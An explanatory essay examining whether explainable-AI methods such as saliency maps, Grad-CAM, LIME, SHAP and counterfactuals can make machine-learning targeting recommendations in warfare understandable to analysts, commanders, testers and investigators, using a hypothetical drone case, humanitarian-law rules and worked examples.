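# Can Explainable AI Make Military Targeting Decisions Comprehensible to Operators and Reviewers?

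## What an operator or reviewer needs to understand about a targeting decision

Explainable AI is a set of methods for giving people information about why an artificial intelligence system produced a particular output. In military targeting, the work of choosing which people and objects to attack, armed forces rely on machine learning to find and identify possible targets and to recommend some of them for attack. Machine learning software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and it makes mistakes, such as identifying a civilian as a fighter. The person who approves an attack and the person who later investigates it usually see the software's answer but not how it got there. An explanation might let either of them notice that something is wrong.

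*Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems by Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), traces decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options for a person to approve, back to the 1970s. The early ones ran on decision trees, which a patient reader could follow branch by branch. Newer ones use deep learning, a form of machine learning built on large neural networks, to recognise weapons, soldiers and tanks in live sensor feeds. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war, ten times what was possible before.

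### From camera to strike

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a street at dusk, where a person is walking near a building with a long object. Software marks the person as a fighter and prints 0.9 beside the label. The object may be a rifle, a shovel, a crutch or a length of pipe.

Several steps come before anyone sees that label. The camera delivers frames, each a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, in which a distant person may be only a few dozen pixels tall. A detection model searches each frame for regions that look like a person or a vehicle and draws a box around each one. A classification model then assigns the contents of the box to one of a fixed list of categories and attaches a confidence score, here the 0.9. Further software combines the label with a location, other intelligence and the weapons within reach to produce a recommendation. The news outlet Al-Monitor (2026)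 describes Maven performing this last step by turning an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighing the available assets and presenting a commander with options. Someone then approves or refuses the recommendation. If they approve it, a weapon strikes, and someone may later review what happened.

The operator's part in a targeting decision can be small. *Special Report*, a 2026 article by Rozouvan for the defence publisher Janes, reports that Palantir's software can automate the process to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved and passed on targeting information from a phone or tablet.

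Planned attacks take longer and involve more people. Defense One (2026), drawing on an account by the journalist Shashank Joshi, lists six steps in the American process. A commander asks for options, an intelligence staff builds a database of thousands of possible targets along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools, and a "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions. A lawyer then advises on consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and an operations staff issues the orders. The person with the long object was not on any list that morning, so much of this checking has to happen before the person walks indoors.

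The label "fighter" also depends on an inference about threat or intent. Preece, Braines and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, separate a lower level of understanding, at which a system detects, identifies and locates objects, from a higher one, at which it works out threat or intent. "Person" and "long object" belong to the lower level, but "fighter" belongs to the higher one because a night watchman with a rifle looks much like a militiaman with a rifle. An explanation that correctly shows that the software detected a gun doesn't explain the harder inference, that the person holding it is a fighter.

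Software may soon do more of the interpreting before a person sees the data. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers agents built on large language models that would combine drone video, intercepted communications and human reports into one picture. In one example, radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 mph and a visual tracker measures it at 38. The agent decides that both readings come from the same vehicle and shows the operator one vehicle. In the dusk case, an agent might link the video to an intercepted phone call and pass on "fighter at building". An explanation of the image classifier would then cover only part of what produced the recommendation. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed in practice.

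### When the weapon itself selects the target

Suppose the camera and classifier are mounted on the munition instead. This is now an autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish the two kinds of system by how an error leads to a death. A decision-support system that mistakes a civilian for a combatant does harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake attacks the civilian unless something stops it.

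Decision support and autonomous weapons differ mainly in when an explanation can help. With decision support, an explanation of this particular 0.9 can reach the operator while they can still refuse. An autonomous weapon does not wait for a person's decision, though a supervisor may be able to override it. The person who launches it therefore has to rely on a general account of what the weapon attacks and where it goes wrong, because there is not yet a specific scene to explain, such as the dusk street and the long object. Blanchard and Bruun list target type, duration and geographical range as controls that people can set at that stage. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that a Swedish drone that did this in 2026 depended on a map that a human had drawn. After a strike, an explanation can still help an investigator if the weapon kept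 or transmitted a record.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises American policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems as requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What a person needs to know to exercise that judgment depends on when they exercise it, and the same machine can either support a decision or act autonomously. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot missile system. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. An explanation on the operator's screen could affect the decision in manual mode, but in auto-fire mode the operator would read it only afterwards.

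### Where the 0.9 comes from

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Developers collect thousands of images, people label each one "fighter" or "civilian", and the network starts with random parameters, the numbers by which it multiplies and adds its way from pixels to an output. For each image it ends with a raw score per category. A standard formula turns the scores into numbers that add up to one. If the dusk image yields 3.1 for "fighter" and 0.9 for "civilian", then

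confidence in "fighter" = e^3.1 / (e^3.1 + e^0.9) ≈ 0.90

During training, the software compares this figure with the human label and computes a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the confidence the network gave to the correct answer. If the label is "fighter", the penalty is about 0.1. If the label is "civilian", the network gave the correct answer a confidence of only 0.1, and the penalty is about 2.3. The software then calculates whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the penalty, and moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a set of parameters that gives low penalties on the training images.

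No step in this procedure records a reason for the output. A network may have tens of millions of parameters, each a number such as −0.0137, and a large share of them contribute to any given output. Engineers don't assign individual parameters to features such as rifles or shadows. Someone could repeat all the arithmetic for the dusk image and get 0.9 again, but still not know from the parameters whether the object or the building behind it had made the difference. Blanchard and Bruun call this the "black box" issue, and include in it the shortage of methods for telling when and how such systems will fail. Explanation methods, such as those that colour the pixels that most affected the output, are attempts to recover something like a reason afterwards.

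The building matters because the penalty doesn't depend on how the network gets the label right. If most of the fighters in the training images stood beside damaged walls, a network that uses damaged walls to predict "fighter" will score well. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the thing to be recognised is called a shortcut. The problem stays hidden until the system is used in a town where everybody lives beside damaged walls. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it processes in use.

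A score of 0.9 is a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs with that score are right 90% of the time. A score that is calibrated on test images can lose that property in a new place. Even with perfect calibration, ten of every hundred people flagged as fighters at 0.9 are not fighters, and the score does not show the operator which ten.

### What the law requires of the person deciding

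Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war, bear directly on the case. The rule of distinction permits attacks only on military objectives. In wars between states, attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians. In other armed conflicts, they must distinguish fighters from people who do not, or no longer, take a direct part in hostilities, according to the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Civilians lose their protection from direct attack only while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Medical and religious personnel are also protected, as are fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Below, "non-combatant" means anyone an attacker may not target, although lawyers often use the word more narrowly.

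A second rule, in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, is that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The treaty doesn't define "doubt" as a percentage, so it doesn't settle whether a score of 0.9 still leaves doubt. A similar rule covers objects. If it is unclear whether the enemy is using a house or school for military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not.

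The third is verification. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. They must also refrain from attacking if the expected harm to civilians, including any civilians inside the building, would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. For example, a second drone pass that takes four minutes may be feasible on a quiet evening but not under fire.

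### Who needs to know what, and how long they have

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a machine-learning system is interpretable without saying to whom. In one of their scenarios, analysts operate the system, a mission commander uses the information they pass along to decide whether to order an attack on a target, and a tribunal may examine the order later.

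The analyst has the least time and the narrowest question, which is whether this flag is one of the wrong ones. To answer it, the analyst needs some idea of what the label rests on (the object, the walk, the wall), whether any independent source supports it, and whether the system is known to do badly at dusk. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account of an invented attack that the monitoring group Airwars published with the AI Now Institute, the analyst has three minutes. The system has scored a man 7 out of 10 for likely membership of the opposing army, and it treats anyone at seven or above as a member. The analyst skims machine-translated social media posts, a chart of contacts and a few location records, skips the rest, and confirms. The story is fiction and isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that supporting evidence on a screen is of little use to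 someone without time to check it. The 1,000 targets of the Iran war's first day average one every 86 seconds. That is not how long anyone spent on a target, since many teams work at once and planners can prepare targets in advance. Still, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 doubted that human checking can keep pace.

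The commander receives a summary, may never see the imagery behind it, and has to weigh that summary against the risk to whoever is in the building. The commander therefore needs to know what the analyst verified, what nobody verified, and how old the intelligence is. This is largely provenance, meaning which sources an output rests on, their age, and who last checked them. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, makes it a basic requirement that each recommendation carry a justification traceable to the data consulted, so that the decision-maker can accept or reject it. The commander may have days to decide on a planned strike, but has minutes at best in the dusk case. Analyst and commander both count as operators here because they use the output to decide on or supervise an attack.

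Testers work before the system enters service, typically over weeks or months. They need to know how the classifier behaves across thousands of people like the one in the dusk street, rather than how it classified that one person. In particular, they need to know whether it relies on something like the damaged wall. An explanation is useful to testers if it exposes a pattern of error that the overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

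Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The lawyer reviewing the weapon therefore needs the testers to explain the conditions under which the system confuses civilians with fighters, in language that does not require statistical training. Preece and colleagues make the same point about field decision-makers without technical training. The weapons review can take months, but a lawyer advising on a particular strike has almost as little time as the commander.

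Investigators have the most time but often the poorest evidence. They need to establish what the operator saw and could have known at 18:40 that evening, though the strike may have destroyed the object. According to Tomsett and colleagues, the system should either store its explanations with its decisions or be able to generate identical explanations later. An investigator who wants to try variations, such as the same figure without the wall, needs the system to respond as it would have on the day, which becomes expensive when developers keep updating the model. Tomsett and colleagues also point out that the enemy would like to know how the system recognises people to avoid recognition, so an army has a reason to keep explanations from outsiders.

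### Four tests of an explanation

Tomsett and colleagues keep the explanation, which is information a system provides, apart from the understanding a person gains from it. The distinction is easy to lose, and a claim that some method makes targeting "explainable" often concerns only the information. For a targeting decision to be reliably comprehensible, an explanation has to pass four tests:

1. It is faithful: it reflects what actually produced the output.
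2. The person who receives it understands it.
3. It helps that person tell right outputs from wrong ones.
4. It does so in the time and conditions of actual use.

An explanation can pass some of these and fail the others. If the software displays "carrying rifle" when the score was based on the wall, the operator understands the message, but it is false. A complete printout of the network's arithmetic is faithful, but no one can use it. A picture that highlights the long object may be faithful and clear but look the same whether the object is a rifle or a pipe. In that case, it doesn't make the operator any better at refusing the wrong strikes.

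The third test matters most for the person in the street. If a system raises a hundred flags at a calibrated confidence of 0.9, ninety of them right and ten wrong, an operator who approves everything approves ten wrong attacks. This is automation bias if the operator gives the advice weight simply because it comes from a system. If an explanation makes the operator warier in general, so that they refuse twenty flags more or less at random, they will refuse about two wrong ones and eighteen right ones. The operator has become more cautious but no better at telling right flags from wrong ones. Refusing correct advice because it came from a system is called algorithm aversion. An explanation that led the operator to refuse nine of the ten wrong flags and only three of the right ones would do what its designers promise. Surveys in which users report more trust in a system cannot distinguish these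 outcomes, since trust may rise for right and wrong outputs alike.

The standard for passing the fourth test depends on the person's role. The analyst has three minutes, in poor light, with other alerts on the screen. A tester can spend a week on one odd result but has to guess what the next town will look like. An investigator has months but can use only the records that were saved.

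## Explanations that score parts of the input

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. When the input is an image, software usually draws the scores over it in colour, producing a saliency map, or heatmap. A map of the dusk image might show red over the long object, yellow over the wall and nothing over the road. Four widely used methods are gradient saliency, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. All four work on a trained classifier without retraining it, but they calculate their scores differently.

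The maps are easy to read, but establishing that they are faithful is much harder because engineers don't already know what the classifier relied on. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by damaging the classifier to see whether the map changes, or by building a classifier that relies on features they know in advance.

### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency uses nearly the same calculation as training, but it keeps the parameters fixed and varies the pixels. For each pixel x, the software computes

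saliency(x) = |∂F/∂x|

where F is the raw score for "fighter" and ∂F/∂x is the rate at which F changes as the pixel gets brighter. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1. If brightening a pixel on the object by 0.01 raises the raw score from 3.100 to 3.104, the gradient there is 0.4. If the same change to a pixel on the wall lowers the score from 3.100 to 3.091, the gradient is −0.9. The vertical bars tell the software to drop the minus sign, so the wall pixel gets 0.9 and looks more important than the object pixel, even though brightening it made "fighter" less likely.

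The gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in a pixel's brightness, but an operator would rather know whether the score would fall if the object were a crutch instead of a rifle. That swap changes many pixels by large amounts, so the gradient is a poor guide to its effect. The gradient can also be close to zero for a feature that matters, because when the image already contains plenty of evidence for a rifle, slightly more barely changes the score. Two variants try to fix such problems. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image with random noise added.

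Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that any faithful method ought to pass in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and recomputed the map each time. This erases what the network learned from those layers, so a map that stays the same cannot be showing what they had learned. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

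Plain gradients passed the test. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how badly the researchers scrambled the parameters. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and needs no training. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores changed, but the bird in the photograph was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake a scrambled network's map for one from the trained network.

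How a method does on these checks depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, used composite pictures in which only one of two objects determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted that object and passed. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is right, since a map can change completely when the network changes and be wrong both times.

Researchers ran most of the early tests on convolutional networks, the older standard design for image recognition. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network and seven newer models that use some form of transformer, a design that relates distant parts of an image to one another. They tested every model on the same 1,000 photographs and counted how often the pixel each method scored highest fell inside a box around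 the object. The objects were large and central, so a random pixel would fall inside the box 61% of the time. For gradient saliency, the rate was 82% on the convolutional network but only 58% to 66% on five of the seven newer models.

A map can be faithful without pointing to the object. If a classifier relies on a damaged wall, for example, the map should point to the wall. But SmoothGrad pointed to the object 70% to 92% of the time on those same five models, so the two methods must often have pointed to different places in the same photograph for the same classifier.

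### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores patches of the image instead of single pixels. Each layer of an image network turns the picture into a stack of coarser grids, called feature maps, and each feature map records how strongly some pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM usually takes the last such layer. It first works out a weight for each feature map k, by averaging the gradient of the "fighter" score over all the cells of that map:

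weight(k) = average over cells of ∂F/∂A_k

Here A_k is the strength of pattern k in a cell. It then scores each cell of the image:

score(cell) = Σ_k weight(k) × A_k(cell), with negative totals set to zero

Suppose one feature map responds to long straight edges and has a weight of 0.6, while another responds to rubble and has a weight of 0.9. A cell on the object with an edge response of 2 and no rubble response scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A cell on the wall with a rubble response of 2 and no edge response scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the wall appears in the hotter colour. The operator sees only the colours, and the feature maps in real networks aren't labelled "edges" or "rubble".

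The grid is coarse, seven cells by seven in several of the models that Nishankar and colleagues tested. If the software enlarges a distant figure 40 pixels tall to fill the frame, each cell spans about six of the original pixels in height, and a hand may share a cell with part of the object it is holding.

Grad-CAM passed the 2018 sanity checks and has passed them since. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which describes a classifier for plant diseases, reports that Grad-CAM's maps became nearly uniform once the classifier's later layers had random parameters. Grad-CAM did less well on a different test, which restores the pixels of a masked image in the order the map ranks them and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence recovers. Grad-CAM and a close relative scored 0.932 and 0.925 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.902 for restoring the pixels in random order.

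The gap was much wider for a classifier of hand signs. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports 0.888 for Grad-CAM against 0.605 for a random order. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order also destroyed the prediction about 2.6 times as fast as deleting them at random. The related method Grad-CAM++ produced sharper maps that closely followed the fingers, but they were less faithful because the network was using the whole hand. An operator would similarly find a crisp outline around a rifle more convincing than a vague blob, though the outline could be the less faithful explanation.

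Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) ran a stricter test in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image, so any accurate map of what the network used had to leave that part blank. Grad-CAM and most methods of its type still gave that part positive scores. Red over the long object therefore does not prove that the classifier used the object.

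Grad-CAM's accuracy depends heavily on the type of model. In the comparison by Nishankar and colleagues, its strongest pixel landed in the box 98% of the time on the convolutional network and 55% of the time on one of the newer models, which is below chance. That model mixes information from the whole image into every cell, and the resulting map had a sharp peak in the wrong place. Even the good results overstate how well the method locates the object. No method tested this way placed more than 60% of its map's total colour within the object's exact outline on any model. Grad-CAM placed only 27% there on the model where it had done worst, compared with 18% for a random map. If a classifier's design has changed since last year, a supplier's evidence that Grad-CAM worked on the old version is therefore little reason to expect it to work on the new one.

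### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) doesn't need access to the inside of the network. The software divides the image into patches of similar colour, hides a random selection of them, and records the classifier's score for the altered image. After many repetitions, it fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. The formula adds a fixed amount for each visible patch, and these amounts are the explanation.

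To see the arithmetic, reduce the dusk image to two features, the object and the location, meaning the building and the ground around the person. Suppose the "fighter" score is 0.10 with neither visible, 0.40 with the object alone, 0.50 with the location alone and 0.90 with both. LIME looks for the closest fit of the form

score ≈ base + a (if the object is visible) + b (if the location is visible)

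No choice of numbers fits exactly, because the object adds 0.30 when the location is hidden and 0.40 when it is visible. If the full image has a weight of 1, each image with one feature hidden a weight of 0.5, and the image with both hidden a weight of 0.25, the best fit gives 0.37 to the object and 0.47 to the location. Equal weights give 0.35 and 0.45. The difference is harmless here, but it comes entirely from the weights someone chose. The software also has to fill the hidden patch with something, such as flat grey, and a classifier that never saw a street with a grey hole in it may be reacting partly to the hole.

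An early demonstration of LIME used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) recount in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that significantly fewer people trusted the classifier after seeing an explanation that exposed this bias. However, the researchers who ran the demonstration already knew about the bias.

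In the 2026 comparison, LIME was the most consistent method at finding the object. Its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box around the object 80% to 94% of the time on all eight models. But LIME was also among the least stable methods when Nishankar and colleagues changed the image very slightly, which is awkward for an operator watching video, where each frame differs a little from the last. LIME is also awkward for an investigator, because rerunning it will give different scores unless the software saved its original random choices.

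Computing time is a smaller problem. LIME took about 1.5 seconds per image and Grad-CAM about 27 milliseconds. The slowest method, which slides a blank square across the image, took 11 seconds. The analyst with three minutes could wait for any of them, but would have little time to check whether the map was right.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players, and the payout is the change in the classifier's score. The rule considers every order in which the features could appear, notes how much each one raises the score on arrival, and averages the results. As a formula, the Shapley value of feature i is

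φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S runs over every group of features that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are visible. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orderings, so each fraction is ½:

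φ(object) = ½ (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.35

φ(location) = ½ (0.50 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.45

The two values add up to 0.80, which is exactly the rise from 0.10 with neither feature to 0.90 with both.

The operator can see from this that the location counted more than the object. An analyst who had assumed the software spotted a rifle now has a reason to look again. But the 0.35 measures how much the object's pixels counted, not whether they show a rifle, so a crutch that the classifier mistakes for a rifle could get the same value.

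The 0.45 also doesn't show whether the location should count. It would be the same whether an armed group uses the building or the damaged wall is only a shortcut. Even if an armed group does use the building, a civilian who lives next door is still a civilian. To check either possibility, the analyst needs evidence from outside the explanation, such as a closer image or a report on who uses the building.

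With more features, the sum soon becomes impossible to compute in full. Two features give four combinations to try, but 50 patches give more than a thousand trillion, so the software tries only a sample of the combinations or groups the patches. Testers can keep the number small by choosing the features themselves. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this by dividing radar images of vehicles into target, shadow and background.

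One version of SHAP for neural networks passed the parameter-scrambling check in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a more demanding test. The researchers used SHAP to score 116 features inside a model, then altered those features directly and measured the effect on the output. SHAP's importance scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.26 in one set-up and 0.28 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores and the measured effects showed no statistically significant agreement on whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The test did not use images, so the figures may not carry over to targeting, but an operator would need the direction to know whether the object counted for or against "fighter".

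### Which method to believe

In the dusk example, three methods give different scores. Shapley values assign 0.35 to the object and 0.45 to the location, weighted LIME assigns 0.37 and 0.47, and hiding one feature at a time from the full image assigns 0.40 and 0.50. All three calculations are correct, but they measure slightly different things. In this case, they all rank the location first.

On real classifiers the differences are often larger. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, note that different explanation methods often give widely different results and that changing a single method's settings can change its results. An armed force can't solve this by picking the best method once and using it for every model, because the best method on one model may not be the best on another. When Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods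 by how well they located the object, the rankings on different models had an average correlation of only 0.35.

Measuring faithfulness directly didn't settle the matter either. One standard measure hides groups of pixels and checks whether the classifier's score changes in line with the attributions. In the same comparison, every method scored between −0.07 and 0.09 on this measure for every model, and the differences between methods were no larger than chance would produce. The researchers used 20 trials per image instead of the usual 100, so a longer test might separate the methods. For now, a supplier's statement that an explanation "scored well on faithfulness" means little without the name of the measure. The operator can't verify that an explanation is correct, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is true of people who receive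 explanations in practice.

### Different classifiers, same explanation

Better software can't remove all of these problems, because an attribution is a summary, and classifiers that behave very differently can have the same attribution. The table compares the dusk classifier, A, with two invented ones.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature visible | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
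| Object alone | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Location alone | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of object | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value of location | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

All three classifiers give the person in the street a score of 0.90, with identical Shapley values. But when the object is hidden, B still scores the scene 0.85 for "fighter", while C scores it 0.20. An operator worried that the software flags anyone who walks past that building cannot tell from the explanation which of these classifiers is running.

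Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method that is both "complete" and "linear". Complete means that the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline. Linear means that when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Suppose a tester wants a rule that uses these scores to decide whether a classifier reacts to changes in some feature, such as the brightness of the wall. If the rule has at least an 80% chance of flagging each classifier that does react, then it also has at least an 80% chance of wrongly flagging some classifier that doesn't. A tester could do as well by ignoring the scores and flagging classifiers at random. The proof builds pairs of models that receive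 the same scores but respond in opposite ways near the image being explained. Ordinary neural networks can represent these models.

This theorem doesn't apply to gradients, because they correctly describe what happens under a small enough change. But Günther and colleagues showed that gradients can still be uninformative. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases, beyond what the prediction itself already rules out. If we know only that a model's output varies smoothly, a gradient at one point is uninformative, because the gradient can change quickly just beside that point and the predictions elsewhere could be anything. SHAP is similarly uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both methods become informative when the model is simple enough, for instance when its gradient can't change quickly or its tree has limited depth.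 The proofs cover tabular data, not images. If the pattern holds more widely, attributions are most dependable for models that a patient reader could already follow without them.

Theorems about all possible models don't establish how well attribution works on the one in use, because training may never produce the models on which it fails. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested real networks as well. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether changing a feature would noticeably change the output. On tabular data, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing. On the three image datasets, every method, including gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, did about as well as guessing. The images were simple, such as handwritten digits, and each feature was a single pixel. Attributions might do better on whole objects, which are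 what an operator cares about, but anyone who wants to rely on them for a particular classifier has to show that they work for that classifier.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

A map would be most useful to a tester if it revealed a shortcut that no one had thought of. Accuracy figures often don't reveal such shortcuts because the test images contain the same shortcuts as the training images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a pneumonia detector that relied on the markers different hospitals put on their X-rays.

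Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps could expose shortcuts a classifier had learned. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one version they pasted a hospital tag onto every image in one category, and in another they blurred the background. They then confirmed that the classifier had learned the shortcut by adding the planted signal to other images, which changed its prediction to that category more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained classifiers without the planted signals, and these switched less than 10% of the time.

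When the tag was in the picture, the maps highlighted it, but they also did so for clean classifiers that ignored it. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For the dog photographs, gradient maps scored 0.71 with the classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 with the one that didn't. A tester who saw the tag highlighted could not have told from the map which classifier was faulty. For the blurred background, no method gave a reliable warning, even to someone who knew what to look for.

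When the tag was not in the picture, the maps gave no usable warning, because a map cannot colour something that isn't there. The maps differed somewhat between faulty and clean classifiers, but a tester with only one classifier has nothing to compare it with. In the dusk case, maps made from images of an undamaged town would not show that the classifier treats damaged walls as a sign of a fighter. In the researchers' accompanying study of 200 people, none of the explanations led participants who had not been warned about the shortcut to conclusively reject the faulty classifiers.

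*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Its evidence also comes from comparing models that use a shortcut with models that don't. The maps may well contain a signal, but someone would still have to find it using only the classifier the army bought.

More recent work pools many maps to look for shortcuts, because a shortcut may be rare, move around the image, or not show up in every map. One technique, described in the *Reproducibility study*, sorts large numbers of maps into clusters, so that images whose maps highlight the corner marker stand out as a group. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises maps by named parts of the picture, which in the dusk case might be "person", "object" and "wall". It found shortcuts that had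 barely affected accuracy and that ordinary testing could have missed.

Pooling doesn't help if people can't see the shortcut even when software points to it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that models can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays and brain scans in ways people can't see, and proposes an automated statistical audit of the maps instead of inspection. These methods all need many images and someone with time to study the results, so they can help a tester but not an analyst with one flag on the screen.

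### Testing a particular suspicion

Defenders of attribution can answer much of this criticism well, because the maps can help developers who already suspect a specific problem. Adebayo and colleagues reached this conclusion for visible shortcuts. They advise choosing images that contain the suspected shortcut and computing the map for the category it is thought to trigger. A tester who suspects that a model relies on damaged walls would gather images of people beside damaged walls, compute maps for "fighter", and check whether they highlight the walls. Li and colleagues did something similar with radar images and found that the background accounted for more than a quarter of the contribution in every model they tried. Günther and colleagues, despite their negative theorems, also accept that uninformative explanations may not be a big problem when people use them to explore data or debug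 code. A developer misled by a map loses some time but can then try something else.

But a tester who already suspects the wall can test it without a map, by pasting the wall into images of civilians, removing it from images of fighters, and counting how many labels change. The 2022 researchers used this kind of test to establish which of their classifiers were faulty. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. They calculated that guaranteeing no false alarms and a more than 90% chance of detecting a real reaction to a ten-pixel watermark would take about 20,000 runs, assuming the model's output can't change too abruptly. A tester with a week could do that many, but the number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of pixels.

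Attributions can quickly suggest which image edits to try first, but the edits are needed to test whether the classifier relies on the highlighted region. The edits also expose false alarms, because a classifier that ignores the wall will keep its labels when the wall is removed. An operator in the middle of a decision usually has one map and no chance to run these tests. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading, so a reviewer should be able to run altered images through the classifier instead of depending on the supplier's maps.

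## Explanations by example, in words, by uncertainty and from inside the model

A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would have altered the output. A tester finds one by removing the wall from an image and seeing the label change. Software can also search for the smallest such change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) attributes the appeal of these methods in finance and healthcare partly to their links with established legal doctrine. In finance, a refused borrower might learn that £3,000 more income would have secured the loan.

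### The smallest change that alters the answer

For the dusk image x, the software looks for an altered image x′ that

minimises distance(x, x′), subject to confidence in "fighter" for x′ < 0.5

Suppose the system flags anyone who scores 0.5 or more, and the search can only hide the object or the location. With classifier A, hiding the location lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.40 and removes the flag, but hiding the object lowers it only to 0.50, so the flag stays. With B, neither change removes the flag, and with C, either one does. All three classifiers had the same Shapley values, so here an operator can learn from the counterfactual, but not from the attribution, whether hiding the object or the location would remove the flag.

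The problem is that a search allowed to change any pixel can flip the label without visibly changing the image. The raw scores for "fighter" and "civilian" were 3.1 and 0.9, a gap of 2.2. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, and the gap changes by 0.05 for each unit of brightness in any one of them. Shifting every pixel by 0.0044 in the right direction closes the gap, since 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.0044 = 2.2. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, that is about one level per pixel, too little for a person comparing the two images to see.

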